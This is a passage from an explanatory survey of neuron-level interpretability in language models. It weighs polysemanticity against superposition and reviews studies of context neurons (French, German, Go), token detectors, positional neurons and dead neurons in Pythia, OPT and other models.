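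To look for facets, a researcher can collect the texts that activate a neuron most strongly and group them by similarity, for instance by comparing the residual stream just before the MLP layer. A single group suggests a monosemantic neuron. Several groups could be facets or unrelated features, and the researcher has to judge whether they share a meaning, which Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge is subjective.

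The judgement is easier to defend if it leads to a prediction. If the neuron's feature is cutlery, the neuron should also be active on teaspoons and steak knives that weren't used to form that description. We can't make such a prediction for a neuron that is active on dice and poetry, because they don't belong to a broader category whose other members should also activate it.

Two features can also seem unrelated but often occur together in the training data. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* says that a network may then use one neuron for a weighted combination of both. Such correlations can be hard for people to notice. Image collections, for example, contain traces of particular cameras and editing software. Measuring how often the two features occur together in the training data would test this explanation. The same article calls the explanation doubtful for the clearest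 cases in language models, where the features are almost certainly unrelated.

### Rotated axes

A layer with enough neurons for all its features may still represent them along directions that don't align with individual neurons. The nonlinearity discourages this, but training doesn't always find the best solution. The post on superposition and polysemanticity adds that such misalignment is more likely when features are rare. Two rare features seldom occur together, so mixing them barely hurts the network's performance, and training does little to separate them. Rarity therefore makes shared neurons more likely with or without superposition, so finding that rare features share neurons doesn't show that superposition is the cause.

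In early layers of Pythia 1B, single neurons detected compound words better than random directions did, which counts against a complete rotation but not against partial misalignment. Researchers can also check the angles between feature directions. Rotation doesn't change these angles, so perpendicular features stay perpendicular even if individual neurons respond to several of them. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by whether feature directions overlap and whether a decoder can still recover the features. In a trained model, researchers have to estimate the directions first. Overlap alone doesn't prove that features outnumber neurons, since even two features in a large layer can have overlapping directions.

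Another way to separate the two cases is to count from both sides. Suppose a layer has $m$ neurons and $n$ features, the average neuron responds to $r$ features, and the average feature activates $s$ neurons. Counting the pairs of a neuron and a feature that activates it gives $mr$ from one side and $ns$ from the other, so

$$n = \frac{mr}{s}$$

Features outnumber neurons only if $r > s$. If 2,048 neurons each respond to 100 phrases and each phrase activates 50 neurons, the layer detects 4,096 phrases. If each phrase instead activates 200 neurons, the layer detects only 1,024, although every neuron looks just as polysemantic.

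The long list of phrases that activate neuron 111 in the smallest Pythia model is evidence only about $r$. The compound-word results suggest that $s$ may be large too, since about 50 neurons in a layer of Pythia 1B could each predict a given phrase well. A proper estimate would need both $r$ and $s$, measured with the same activation threshold, and a list of phrases that are not compositions of fewer features.

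### Sharing by chance

Neurons can also become shared by accident when there are enough for every feature. Lecomte and colleagues explained how in *Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary report from 2023. Their network resembles the basic toy model, but it has no biases, training presents only one feature at a time, and a penalty $\lambda$ discourages large activations. If $W_i$ lists how strongly feature $i$ affects each of the $m$ neurons, the loss is

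$$L = \sum_i \left[(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)^2 + \sum_{j \neq i}\text{ReLU}(W_i \cdot W_j)^2 + \lambda \lVert W_i\rVert_1\right]$$

The first term rewards the network for representing the feature, the second penalises interference, and the third favours using few neurons.

Training starts from small random weights, so each feature affects every neuron a little. If we ignore interference and constant factors, the first term makes each weight grow at a rate of $(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)$ times its size, while the penalty makes every weight shrink at the same rate, $\lambda$. Weights larger than $\lambda/(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)$ therefore grow, and smaller ones shrink towards zero. As $\lVert W_i\rVert$ approaches 1, this threshold rises and more weights fall below it, until only one neuron represents the feature, usually the one that had the largest weight at the start.

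Two features may happen to have their largest starting weights on the same neuron. If the two weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and the neuron stops representing at least one of them. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU at the output removes the interference, so nothing causes the features to separate. The neuron then represents one feature with positive activations and the other with negative ones.

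With $m$ neurons, any two features have a $1/m$ chance of starting on the same neuron and a $1/2$ chance of having opposite signs there. There are about $n^2/2$ pairs among $n$ features, so about $n^2/(4m)$ neurons should end up shared. For 256 features, that is 64 shared neurons out of 256, or 4 out of 4,096. Lecomte and colleagues trained networks across this range of sizes and found the formula fairly accurate.

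Widening a layer can help show whether its neurons are shared because they are scarce or by chance. If scarcity is the only cause, sharing should stop once there are as many neurons as features. If neurons are shared by chance, doubling the number of neurons only halves the number of shared ones, and some sharing continues until the number of neurons approaches the square of the number of features. With 256 features and 512 neurons, the expected number of shared neurons is 32 if sharing happens by chance and zero if it comes only from scarcity.

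The two explanations also differ in which features should share a neuron. Under scarcity, these should be mainly rare and unimportant features in every training run. In the chance model, all features are equally useful and the starting weights decide which ones share, so retraining from different starting weights should produce different pairs. The exact pairs could also vary between runs under scarcity, so it is more useful to compare the kinds of features that share in each run.

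The number of features per neuron may be the most practical way to distinguish chance from superposition. In the chance model, a neuron represents at most two features. Even without that limit, if there were as many features as neurons and each feature were assigned to one random neuron, only about one neuron in nine million would have ten or more. Chance alone is therefore a poor explanation for neurons that respond to dozens of unrelated phrases, unless each phrase also activates many neurons. In that case, testing the chance explanation requires counting both the features per neuron and the neurons per feature.

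It is unclear how far the mechanism applies to language models. After a GELU, a neuron can't use large negative activations to represent a second feature, although a gated neuron can. Language models are not usually trained with this penalty, but *What Causes Polysemanticity?* found that noise in the neurons can also produce incidental polysemanticity. A reader of the original report objected that sharing would probably decline if features sometimes occurred together in training. The researchers agreed that this was worth testing, but expected that most unrelated features would rarely occur together.

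They also suggested undoing accidental sharing by copying the neuron, halving the output weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their input weights and continuing training. Each copy might then take over one of the features. They did not report trying this, and success would not prove that the sharing was accidental, because adding a neuron would also help if the cause were a shortage of neurons. It is still an open question whether a trained model's weights are enough to tell the two causes apart.

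### Shared word form

A neuron that responds to "river bank" and "savings bank" may simply detect the word "bank". In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) tested how much of the overlap between neurons comes from shared words. They compared pairs of sentences in a two-by-two design, illustrated here with the word "plant":

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "plant" (factory) and "plant" (factory) | "plant" (factory) and "plant" (living thing) |
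| **Different word** | "plant" and "factory" | "plant" and an unrelated word |

The sentences came from SemCor, a collection in which people marked the sense of each word. Ait Hou and Hwa chose 407 ambiguous nouns and verbs with at least five sentences for each of two senses. They could form synonym pairs for only 251 of these words, but the words with and without synonyms did not differ significantly in a related comparison. Ait Hou and Hwa tested nine models from the BERT, ELECTRA, GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 families, with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In each model, they recorded the activations of the MLP neurons at the last token of each target word.

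In every model, the same word with different meanings produced more similar activations than different words with the same meaning. In the largest, Llama 2 70B, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for the same word and 0.076 for different words. SemCor's text dates from the 1960s, so Ait Hou and Hwa repeated the test in three of the models with 20 nouns from Wikipedia and got the same result.

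To compare layers, they calculated

$$R = \frac{\text{same word, different meaning} - \text{different word, same meaning}}{\text{same word, same meaning} - \text{different word, different meaning}}$$

where each entry is an average similarity. $R$ is 0 if word and meaning contribute equally, and 1 if the word accounts for all of the overlap. In GPT-2, it fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last. Shared words therefore matter most in early layers, which is also where researchers have looked for shared phrase neurons.

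Much of the effect may come from the token vectors, which are the same for every occurrence of a word. GPT-2's token vectors already give an $R$ of 0.71 before any layer has acted on them. Ait Hou and Hwa argue that the slightly higher value in the first layer shows that the MLP strengthens the effect. But $R$ falls to 0.63 by the second layer, which fits the simpler explanation that neurons get the word's identity from the token vectors and later layers gradually add its meaning.

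They also looked for neurons that each respond consistently to one word, and more strongly to that word than to others. In GPT-2, 67.3% of these word detectors responded about equally to both senses of their word, and only 0.1% distinguished strongly between the senses. A neuron that responds equally to both senses may represent just one feature, the word itself, but someone who counts the senses as two features would call it polysemantic.

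Ait Hou and Hwa adjusted a standard polysemanticity score to account for neurons that detect particular words. About 10% of the GPT-2 neurons originally flagged as polysemantic then no longer qualified. They consider this a lower bound because the correction covered only the 50 strongest detectors for each word. They also report that about 57% of the input pairs that activated flagged neurons shared a word, but all of these inputs contained ambiguous words, so the figure does not apply to text in general.

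The ablations, which fixed neurons at their average activation, gave mixed results. Ablating the neurons selective for one sense of a word raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by 2.62 on sentences with that sense and by 0.10 on sentences with the other. Ablating the neurons selective for the other sense raised perplexity by only 0.55 on sentences with that sense. Ablating random neurons had a larger effect on those same sentences, lowering perplexity by 0.64.

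Shared word form cannot explain why single neurons separated compound words so well, because every negative example contained one of the two words. But it could inflate the list of phrases that appear to activate a neuron for unrelated reasons. Phrases that share a word should count as one entry on that list unless the neuron is inactive on that word in other phrases.

The study doesn't address phrases with no word in common, or how a model joins two words. Ait Hou and Hwa do not deny that superposition exists. Their results show that researchers should remove the effect of shared words before attributing the remaining overlap to superposition.

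### From an observation to its possible explanations

| Observation | Explanations it leaves open |
|---|---|
| A probe does badly with one neuron and well with several | Union, composition, rotated axes, superposition |
| Each positive example activates only one of the selected neurons | Union |
| Each positive example activates all of the selected neurons | Composition, duplicate neurons, rotated axes, superposition |
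| The inputs that activate a neuron share a meaning | Facets of a broader feature |
| The inputs share a word but not a meaning | A detector for that word |
| The inputs share neither | Correlated features, rotated axes, chance, superposition |
| Neurons detect the features no better than random directions | Rotated axes, with or without superposition |
| The layer has more independent, recoverable features than neurons | Superposition |

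In two surveys from 2026, researchers conclude that polysemantic neurons alone do not establish superposition. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues describe superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. They point out that sparse autoencoders can find interpretable units even where there is no superposition, so feature counts that rely on them should be treated with caution. They also set a stricter standard for calling a neuron polysemantic, which is that changing its activation must affect the model's behaviour for both concepts. In the other survey, Shi and colleagues write that nobody has yet measured how much rotated axes, the effects of training and a shortage of neurons each contribute to polysemanticity in a trained model.

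## Language and code detectors in middle layers: a test for dedicated neurons

The language of a text affects the prediction of every word, while a phrase such as "social security" matters for only a token or two. Gurnee and colleagues therefore expected context features, such as whether a text is in French, to have dedicated neurons. If French shared a neuron with other features, the resulting errors could recur throughout a passage. Context features can also occur together, as when a web page contains HTML, JavaScript and English, or a speech in French quotes a German law.

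The researchers didn't expect a perfect separation. Even a common and important feature probably has rare features that hardly ever occur with it, and it could share a neuron with them with little interference. For example, a neuron that detects French might also respond to something that appears once in millions of tokens and never in French text.

### The French, Go and patent neurons

Gurnee and colleagues found candidate neurons by training one-neuron probes on activations averaged over passages, then recorded each candidate's activation on every token. They published 24 example neurons, including ones for French, for the programming language Go and for documents from the US patent office. The additional language neurons come from the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, the code neurons from the 1-billion-parameter model, and the neurons for a text's source from the largest model, which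 has 6.9 billion parameters. Each neuron is active on most tokens inside its context and on few outside it.

A neuron could produce this pattern by detecting words that are common in one context, so the researchers compared the same token in different contexts. Many programming languages use the keyword "return", but neuron 3108 of layer 6 in Pythia 1B (1B.L6.N3108) is active on "return" only in Go code. Because the token is the same, the difference must come from the surrounding text. The researchers suggest that such neurons help the model distinguish different uses of a token. In Go, for example, "return" is often followed by "nil", which is unlikely in Python.

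### What happens without the neuron

To find out whether the models use these neurons, the researchers set one neuron at a time to zero on every token and measured the loss. In the smallest model, this raised the loss on French passages by 8% on average, a large effect for one of 12,288 neurons. In the largest model, it raised the loss by only 0.2%.

Loss in other contexts barely changed, but this is almost inevitable because fixing a neuron at zero can't make much difference on English text if it is already near zero there. The size of the effect inside the neuron's own context is more informative.

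The 8% and the 0.2% may not be directly comparable, because Gurnee and colleagues don't specify which feature the second figure concerns, and their examples from the largest model identify sources of text, not languages. If the effect of a single neuron does shrink with model size, there are at least two possible reasons.

One possible explanation is redundancy. The largest model has 43 times as many neurons as the smallest, and several of its neurons may detect the same context, so that ablating one has little effect. If so, ablating them together should have a much larger effect than ablating any one of them.

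The other is that the model relies less on the feature itself, or uses it for a narrower purpose. An average over a passage can't distinguish a slight effect on every token from a strong effect on a few. If ablation raises the loss by 20% on one token in a hundred and leaves the rest unchanged, the average rises by about 0.2%. Measuring the loss on each token would distinguish the two cases.

### A German neuron during training

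Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, examined what one context neuron does. Gurnee and Nanda co-wrote the paper, so it is a follow-up and not an independent replication. The neuron, number 669 in layer 3 of the smallest Pythia model, is active on German text. A probe using only this neuron separated German tokens from English ones with an F1 of 0.97. The comparison included no Dutch or Swedish, so it can't show by itself that the neuron is specific to German.

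Fixing the neuron at its average value on English text raised the loss on German text by more than 10%. The researchers then separated the neuron's direct effect on the final prediction from its indirect effect through later layers. To measure the direct effect, they ran the model normally, saved the outputs of all later layers, and ran it again with the neuron fixed and the saved outputs put back in, so that only the neuron's own contribution to the prediction could change. To measure the indirect effect, they kept the neuron's original direct contribution and let the later layers respond to the fixed value.

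The German neuron has two large effects. It directly raises the probability of common German tokens, and it influences neurons in later layers that detect the beginning of a common German word sequence and predict the next token, but only if the German neuron is active. On 189 three-token sequences, ablating the German neuron eventually more than doubled the loss. The researchers picked these sequences because they depend on the neuron, so the result is weak evidence about German word sequences in general.

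Quirke and colleagues used checkpoints, copies of the model that Pythia's developers saved throughout training, to trace how this arrangement developed. The neuron and the ability to predict the German sequences both appeared around checkpoint 10. At first, the model relied little on the neuron to predict German text. Ablating it at checkpoint 20 raised the loss on that text by only 0.4%, although the neuron already detected German well. By checkpoint 100, ablating it raised the loss by more than 10%.

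The growing dependence on the German neuron didn't make the model noticeably better at predicting the sequences. Quirke and colleagues speculate that this dependence reduces interference. Neurons that detect word sequences are probably shared between features, so unrelated English text may partly activate them. Making their activation also depend on the German neuron would prevent these false detections. A dedicated neuron for a context would then make it easier for other features to share neurons. The experiments didn't test this idea.

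The study also found 229 neurons, nearly 2% of the model's total, that separated German from English with an F1 of at least 0.85 at some point in training. Most lost this ability within a few checkpoints, and ablating most of them had no noticeable effect on the loss. A researcher who probed the model around checkpoint 10 would have found many apparent German neurons that the model hardly used.

### Why monosemanticity is hard to prove

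Gurnee and colleagues think their context neurons are monosemantic, but emphasise that this is extremely difficult to prove, partly because the features are hard to define. The French neuron is also active on French names in English text, and many of the code neurons are inactive on comments inside code. These exceptions make sense, since a French name is in some way French and a comment is usually plain English. But they mean that the labels don't quite describe the features, and a researcher who adjusts the definition after seeing each exception can make almost any neuron look monosemantic.

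Very rare second meanings are a more serious problem. Suppose French makes up 0.1% of a collection of 10 billion tokens, and the French neuron responds just as strongly to an unrelated phrase that occurs once in 10 million tokens. A random sample of a million tokens has about a 90% chance of not containing the phrase. The 20 strongest activations in the whole collection are even less likely to include it. The phrase occurs 1,000 times, against 10 million French tokens, so it has only about a 0.2% chance of appearing among them.

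The researchers recommend looking at the strongest activations in kinds of text that should contain little French, where far fewer French tokens can outrank the phrase. The text must still contain the phrase, and it will still include French names and quotations.

Other checks help to refine an interpretation, but all of them have gaps.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
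| Strongest activations in all text | The neuron's main feature | Weaker or rarer second features |
| Average activation for each vocabulary token | A broader or narrower feature than the label suggests | Features that depend on combinations of tokens |
| The same token in several contexts | Whether the context matters, apart from the word | Contexts left out of the comparison |
| Effect on the probability of each next token | What the neuron contributes directly to the prediction | Effects that pass through later layers |
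| Ablation | Whether the model relies on the neuron | Redundant neurons, and effects on a few tokens |
| Strongest activations outside the expected context | Rare second features | Features absent from the chosen text |

Multiplying a neuron's output weights by the matrix that turns the residual stream into predictions shows which next tokens the neuron directly makes more or less likely. This calculation uses only the model's weights. Gurnee and colleagues did it for neurons active on punctuation at the end of a sentence. These neurons made most capitalised tokens more likely and most lowercase tokens less likely, as expected. The lowercase exceptions included "amazon" and "wordpress", which suggests that the neurons also help to predict web addresses after a full stop. The same calculation would have missed the German neuron's influence on later neurons.

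### Features without a usable neuron

Gurnee and colleagues didn't find a falsehood neuron, but this isn't strong evidence against the toy models, because a model trained to predict internet text may gain little from representing whether a statement is false.

Prefixes and suffixes also lacked dedicated neurons. They are useful for prediction, but the token's vector already contains them, so an MLP layer does not need to compute them. The toy models' predictions about neurons can apply only to features that a layer needs its nonlinearity to detect.

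One-neuron probes found candidate neurons for facts about people, but ablating them one at a time made little difference to the model's answers. These neurons meet the probing standard for a dedicated neuron but, unlike the French neuron, lack supporting evidence from ablation.

### Groups of neurons in newer models

Studies of newer models mostly examine groups of neurons. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, tested three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. They compared English, Spanish, Chinese and code, and separately compared four academic subject areas. If $M_{d,n}$ is the average size of neuron $n$'s activation on texts from domain $d$, the neuron's share for that domain is

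$$\sigma_{d,n} = \frac{M_{d,n}}{\sum_{d'} M_{d',n}}$$

With four domains, a neuron with no preference has a share of 0.25 for each. For languages and code, between 0.65% and 1.14% of neurons had a share above 0.6 for one domain. For academic subjects, none of the 939,008 neurons did, although a probe using many activations could identify the subject with more than 85% accuracy.

The researchers then zeroed the 2% of neurons most selective for each domain and compared the increase in loss with that from zeroing the same number of random neurons. For languages and code, the extra loss in the neurons' own domain averaged 1.82 nats in the smallest model and 3.37 in the largest. An increase of 3.37 nats cuts the probability the model gives the correct token to about 1/29 of its previous value. Loss in the other domains hardly changed. For the academic subjects, the effect was much less selective,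 at most 2.4 times as large in the neurons' own subject as in the others.

These results fit the idea that languages and code have dedicated neurons and narrower topics don't. They also make redundancy a more plausible explanation for the small effect of a single neuron in a large model. In the 7-billion-parameter model, zeroing the 2,293 neurons most selective for Chinese raised the loss on Chinese by 6.09 nats. But the study didn't ablate neurons one at a time, so it can't show how much any one contributes.

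The share also favours features that are active throughout a passage. Suppose a neuron has a background activation of 0.1 on every token, except for an activation of 5 on one biology term in every hundred tokens of biology text. Its average is about 0.15 on biology and 0.1 on each of the other three subjects, so its share for biology is only 0.33, far below the threshold of 0.6, even though it detects the term very clearly. The result for academic subjects therefore rules out neurons that are active on most tokens of a biology text and few tokens of other texts, but not neurons for particular biological concepts.

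Selective neurons needn't be monosemantic either. Zeroing the code neurons reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems in English, by 16 to 24 percentage points more than zeroing random neurons. Some of these neurons may represent a broader feature that code and arithmetic share, or the group may include neurons that respond to both for unrelated reasons. Le and Li (2026) reached a similar conclusion for English, Chinese and Vietnamese in *CRANE*. Ablating the neurons relevant to one language left performance in the others mostly, but not completely, intact, so they called the neurons "language-selective but non-exclusive". They also criticised earlier studies for choosing neurons by activity alone, since a neuron can be more active for one language without being necessary for the model's performance in that language.

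The evidence for neurons dedicated to single programming languages is more mixed than the Go neuron alone would suggest. Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, examined 11 programming languages and English in two models, CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They measured how often each neuron was active in each language, kept the neurons whose activity was concentrated in one or two languages, and ablated about 400 per language. For C# and Java, they had difficulty finding neurons whose removal affected only that language. Both closely resemble several other languages in the set, so the models may represent what these languages share instead of each language separately. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025), which selected neurons by their effect on the loss as well as their activity, reports some that are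 specialised for single programming languages and others that matter for code in general.

### Which layers contain them

Gurnee and colleagues found their context neurons mostly in middle layers. Later studies disagree about where such neurons are, partly because they use different models and different definitions of a selective neuron. Armstrong and colleagues found that neurons selective for Spanish and Chinese cluster in the final layers, while those for English and code are spread evenly across layers. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) examined 21 languages in models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and found language neurons mainly in deeper layers, with some overlap between related languages. For programming languages, Kargaran and colleagues found most of the selective neurons in the early layers, but neurons exclusive to one language tended to be in the last layers.

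Some context-sensitive neurons are even in the first layer. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, found hundreds of them in GPT-2 Small, using the model's weights and a single sample text. An attention head computes a weighted average over the tokens so far, with weights that depend on each token's position and identity. The head divides these weights by their total so that they add up to 1. In heads that spread their attention widely, many tokens contribute to this total, so it stays fairly constant within one kind of text. Gibson measured the totals on the sample text and treated them as fixed.

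With the totals fixed, every token in the vocabulary has a constant effect on each neuron. If $x_i$ is the token at position $i$, the surrounding text contributes approximately

$$\sum_i p_i\, c_j(x_i)$$

to the input of neuron $j$. Here $p_i$ depends only on the position, and $c_j(x_i)$ is the amount by which that token raises or lowers the neuron's input. Sorting the vocabulary by $c_j$ shows which contexts the neuron responds to. For neuron 704, "favour", "Labour" and "colour" are among the tokens that raise the input most, while "favor", "color" and "Texas" lower it. The neuron distinguishes Commonwealth from American English by adding up many weak cues. It wasn't active on the sample text, so its discovery didn't depend on that text containing British spellings.

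Gibson compared the approximation with the heads' actual contribution on 1,000 texts. The median correlation across the neurons was 0.95. The approximation was less accurate for texts, including the Bible, with an unusual proportion of common words such as "the".

This method shows that a neuron is sensitive to a context, but not that it is dedicated to that context. Gibson kept the current token fixed at "the" and measured only the contribution of the surrounding text. A first-layer neuron also receives the current token directly, and may respond to particular words whatever the context. At least six neurons respond to programming, and they share many of their top tokens, so none of them is the layer's only code detector. The published list is also incomplete, because Gibson had a language model, DeepSeek R1, label the neurons and leave out those whose top tokens didn't look like ordinary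 words.

The context neurons in GPT-2's first layer are consistent with the results on Pythia. Pythia's first MLP layer receives only the current token, whereas GPT-2's also receives the output of that layer's attention heads, which summarises the surrounding text. The earliest layer that can contain a context neuron therefore depends on the architecture. The prediction that context features have dedicated neurons doesn't require those neurons to be in the middle of the model.

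## Neurons that detect single tokens and common n-grams

The experiments described so far start from a feature a researcher chooses, such as "this text is French", and look for neurons that detect it. Researchers can also start from the neurons and catalogue what activates each one. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis did this in *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2024) for models from Meta's OPT family with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. In the early layers, they found thousands of neurons that each detect a single word, and many more that were never active. Elhage and colleagues had instead expected the early neurons of language models to be extremely polysemantic.

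### The rule for a detector

OPT's neurons use ReLU, so an inactive neuron has an activation of exactly zero and adds nothing to the residual stream. Pythia's neurons use GELU, which gives nonzero outputs for negative inputs, such as −0.16 for an input of −1. A catalogue of Pythia's neurons would therefore need a threshold for "active", and the results would depend on that threshold.

Voita and colleagues ran more than 5 million tokens of encyclopedia articles, mathematics problems, online discussions and computer code through the models and recorded which neurons were active at each token. A neuron counts as a token detector if it passes three steps:

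1. Five or fewer tokens account for at least 95% of the occasions on which the neuron is active.
2. The researchers list every token on which the neuron is active at least 95% of the time.
3. Together, the listed tokens also account for at least 95% of the occasions on which the neuron is active.

Suppose a neuron is active 1,000 times: 600 times on "title", 300 on "titles", 70 on "Title" and 30 on other tokens. Three tokens account for 97% of its activity, so it passes the first step. But suppose "Title" occurs 100 times in the text. The neuron is active on only 70% of those occurrences, so the token is left off the list. The other two tokens account for only 90% of the activity, so the neuron isn't a detector.

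In probing terms, the rule requires 95% recall for each listed token and 95% precision for the whole list. The researchers measured precision on ordinary text, which avoids the base-rate problem of probing datasets. The rule ignores how strongly a neuron activates, so a neuron with an activation of 10 on "title" and 0.01 on a hundred other words would fail.

The rule is otherwise lenient, with no minimum number of activations and no requirement that the listed tokens have anything in common. In most cases, the tokens were variants of one word, differing in capitalisation, ending or a preceding space.

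For trigrams, the researchers used the same percentages but allowed up to 50 trigrams in the first step. A neuron that detects a two-word phrase could pass if the phrase follows a few dozen different words. A neuron that is active on 50 unrelated trigrams could also pass, so a "trigram detector" in this sense may be a shared neuron.

### How the detectors are spread over layers

The 66-billion-parameter OPT model has 64 layers of 36,864 neurons each. Only about 0.2% of these neurons, 5,351 in total, are token detectors, but they cover more than 10,000 tokens, about a fifth of the model's vocabulary.

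No layer covers more than about 1,500 tokens, and each covers mostly different tokens from the layers before it. Voita and colleagues compare this to an ensemble, in which several models divide up a task. Neurons in each layer also detect mostly new trigrams. In models with fewer than 13 billion parameters, the number of token detectors rises over the first layers and then falls. Larger models have many from the first layer.

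This division of words among layers makes it harder to judge whether features outnumber neurons. A layer may have no dedicated neuron for a word because an earlier layer already has one, so a fair count would compare the number of words with the number of neurons in all the layers that detect them.

### Detectors that suppress their own tokens

A neuron for "school" seems redundant, since the residual stream already contains the identity of the current token. The output weights suggest what such neurons might do. From these weights, Voita and colleagues worked out which next tokens each detector makes more or less likely. These are three of their examples from the 66-billion-parameter model:

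| Tokens that activate the neuron | More likely next | Less likely next |
|---|---|---|
| "title", "titles" | "holder", "holders", "sponsor" | "title", "titles" |
| "weather" | "patterns", "conditions" | "weather" |
| "school", "schools", "schooling" | "girl", "boy", "district" | "school", "schools" |

The middle column is unsurprising because "title holder" and "weather patterns" are common phrases. The pattern in the last column was new, with more than 80% of the token detectors pointing away from their own trigger tokens, whereas a random direction would do so about half the time.

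Voita and colleagues conclude that the detectors remove information about the current token. A layer can only add to the residual stream, so it removes information by adding its opposite. Other researchers had assumed that later additions only obscure this information.

The weights may also have a simpler explanation. English rarely repeats a word immediately, and a detector whose output points away from "school" makes the model less likely to predict "school" again. One detector in layer 10 fits this explanation slightly better. It is active on forms of "he", "him" and "himself", but it most strongly suppresses forms of "his", which isn't among its triggers. "His" is as unlikely to follow "he" as a second "he" is. The two effects are hard to separate in OPT because it uses the same vector for a token as an input and as a prediction. To tell them apart, one could ablate the detectors and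 test whether a probe then identifies the current token more easily in later layers.

### Neurons that respond to position

Some neurons in OPT are active at certain positions in a text, whatever the text is about. To find them, Voita and colleagues calculated how much a token's position reveals about whether a neuron is active. If $f_t$ is how often the neuron is active at position $t$, and $f$ is the average over all $T$ positions, this mutual information is

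$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[f_t \log\frac{f_t}{f} + (1-f_t)\log\frac{1-f_t}{1-f}\right]$$

The measure is zero if the neuron is equally active at every position, and the researchers selected neurons with a value above 0.05. Ten of these neurons in the second layer of the smallest model switch on and off at regular intervals. Their active ranges are offset, so together they cover all 2,048 positions. When the researchers trained models of this size themselves, such neurons appeared only late in training.

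A positional neuron is active on thousands of unrelated phrases, so a list of those phrases would make it look highly polysemantic. Checking how the neuron's activity varies with position can reveal this before anyone attributes the list to superposition.

### Neurons that are never active

Voita and colleagues call a neuron *dead* if it is never active on a large and varied collection of text. Their collection had more than 20 million tokens and included parliamentary debates, legal documents and medical abstracts. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of the neurons were dead. All the dead neurons were in the first half of the network, and in the layers with the most dead neurons, the other neurons were also active most rarely.

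They suggest that early layers have more neurons than they need. These layers detect mostly shallow patterns such as words, which may be few enough for many to have their own neuron. Later layers represent meanings, and there are too many for that. Elhage and colleagues also assumed that early layers detect words and phrases, but concluded the opposite because they considered these features extremely rare.

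A neuron that never activates on 20 million tokens may detect a very rare pattern. If those tokens were a random sample, the neuron's true activation rate would be below about 1 in 7 million tokens, with 95% confidence. OPT's training text had 180 billion tokens, so a pattern just under that limit could have occurred about 27,000 times during training. Voita and colleagues point out that a neuron detecting such a rare pattern would still support the idea of dedicated neurons. Such a neuron would also contradict the density prediction, since features this rare should be among the last to get dedicated neurons.

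### Why OPT and Pythia might differ

Gurnee and colleagues found that Pythia's early neurons for compound words are also active on many unrelated phrases. The two results can both be true, because each study describes only the neurons that its method selects. A layer with a few hundred token detectors and thousands of neurons shared among phrases would produce both. The detector rule excludes 99.8% of the neurons in the 66-billion-parameter model and does not test whether those neurons are shared.

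The methods also test for different things. A neuron that detects "security" after any word could count as a token detector in the OPT analysis but would fail the compound-word test. The compound-word analysis left out Pythia's first layer, which can't detect phrases.

That explains how both kinds of neuron could exist, but not which features get their own neurons. The explanation closest to the toy models is that more frequent features do. "High school" can't be more frequent than "school", so words should get dedicated neurons before the phrases that contain them. But the 21 compounds all came from the thousand most frequent bigrams, and some of the 10,000 tokens with detectors may well be rarer than those compounds. Voita and colleagues didn't compare the frequency of these tokens with that of the rest of the vocabulary. Even that comparison wouldn't isolate the effect of frequency, because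 words and phrases differ in other ways, such as the need to combine two tokens to detect a phrase.

The activation function could matter too. A GELU lets small values through, which makes it harder for a neuron to be active on only one thing. But small values can't explain the Pythia results, because some neurons were more active on unrelated inputs than on "social security". In toy models, Jermyn and colleagues obtained mostly monosemantic networks with either ReLU or GELU, although GELU required a slightly different training procedure. With ReLU, changing only the learning rate produced networks with the same loss but very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. The difference between OPT and Pythia could therefore come from training settings unrelated to frequency or importance.

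The OPT data can partly isolate only one explanation, size, because all the OPT models use ReLU. Larger OPT models have more detectors, and their neurons respond to fewer different n-grams. The largest Pythia model that Gurnee and colleagues tested has 6.9 billion parameters, so some of the contrast with the 66-billion-parameter OPT model probably comes from size. Applying the detector rule to Pythia and OPT models of similar size would remove the difference in size, but not differences in training text or architecture.

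Architecture alone can make a large difference. The 350-million-parameter OPT model has no dead neurons, and its neurons respond to many more n-grams than those of the other models. Voita and colleagues attribute this to its LayerNorm, which comes after each attention and MLP block instead of before it. This placement doesn't change which words and phrases are worth detecting.

### Unused neurons beside shared ones

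If neurons are shared because they are scarce, a layer shouldn't contain both shared and unused neurons. In the account of Scherlis and colleagues, features share neurons because a layer has limited capacity, and moving one feature to an unused neuron would reduce interference without harming the others. The evidence for shared neurons comes from Pythia, and the evidence for unused ones comes from OPT. But if many phrase neurons in OPT's early layers are also shared, scarcity alone can't explain the sharing.

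Training may barely favour the unused neuron because sharing adds so little to the loss. In the earlier calculation with two equally important features, sharing one dimension adds $p^2/3$ to the loss, while ignoring one feature adds about $p/3$. At a density of $p = 0.01$, giving the second feature its own dimension would therefore reduce the loss by only about 1% as much as representing it at all. The benefit could be even smaller for phrases of the same length, since two different ones never end at the same token. Features may also share a neuron by chance, as Shi and colleagues note.

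Another reply is that training can't use the dead neurons, so the remaining ones are scarce. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026) explains why a dead neuron may stay dead. When a ReLU outputs zero, the neuron receives no training signal, so its weights stop changing. But in a language model the earlier layers keep changing, and their output may activate the neuron again.

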